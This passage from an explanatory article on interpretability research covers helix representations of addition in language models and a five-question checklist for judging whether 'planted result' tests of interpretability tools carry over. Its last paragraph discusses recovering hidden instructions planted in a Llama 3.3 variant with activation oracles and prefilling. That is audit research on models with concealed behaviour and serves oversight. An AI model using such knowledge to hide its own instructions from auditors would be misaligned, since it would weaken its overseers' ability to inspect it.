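At the last token, where the model produces its answer, the activations fitted the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two original helices into this one, although they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network. The evidence was also weaker for Llama-3.1 8B than for the other two models. On three of five other number tasks, the general-purpose summary performed better than the helix, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

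In this case, a hypothesis carried over. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea of the Clock from the small network and looked for it in larger ones. Researchers who searched Llama-3.1 8B for a carry digit had only limited success, possibly because the model adds on circles and doesn't need one. Investigators can thus learn from small networks what to look for in larger models, but this doesn't show that a tool will find a structure nobody has thought of. Even these larger models are far smaller than today's frontier models. Research on belief states has not come as far, moving only from invented processes to a process planted in ordinary-looking text.

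### A checklist for planted results

A reader can judge how far a planted result is likely to carry over by asking five questions.

1. How many training recipes did the researchers use? With only one, the result may depend on the recipe more than on the tool. A stronger test includes models that learned the structure during broad training or by distillation, matches how strongly they show it, and checks that training hasn't damaged their other abilities.
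2. How large were the models? A result that holds at several sizes is more convincing than a result at one size, even a large one, because it shows whether performance rises or falls with scale.
3. Did the tool need a reference model? If so, it may help a developer find out what one stage of training changed, but it can't reveal what a frontier model learned in its original training.
4. How well did a black-box investigator do with the same number of queries and the same amount of time? Only the advantage over that investigator is evidence for looking inside.
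5. What kind of truth did the tester know? A known rule can confirm what an investigator reports about the world, but not what she reports about the network's mechanism. The planted structure should also resemble what scientists hope to find, and a single secret word doesn't.

For example, activation oracles did fairly well at recovering hidden instructions from a version of Llama 3.3, one of the larger models used in tests with planted secrets, without needing a reference model. But the secrets were all created the same way, and the hidden instruction was a sentence in the prompt rather than a regularity learned from data. Prefilling also did far better. The result is a reason to try oracles on larger models, but not to expect them to find knowledge that questioning would miss.
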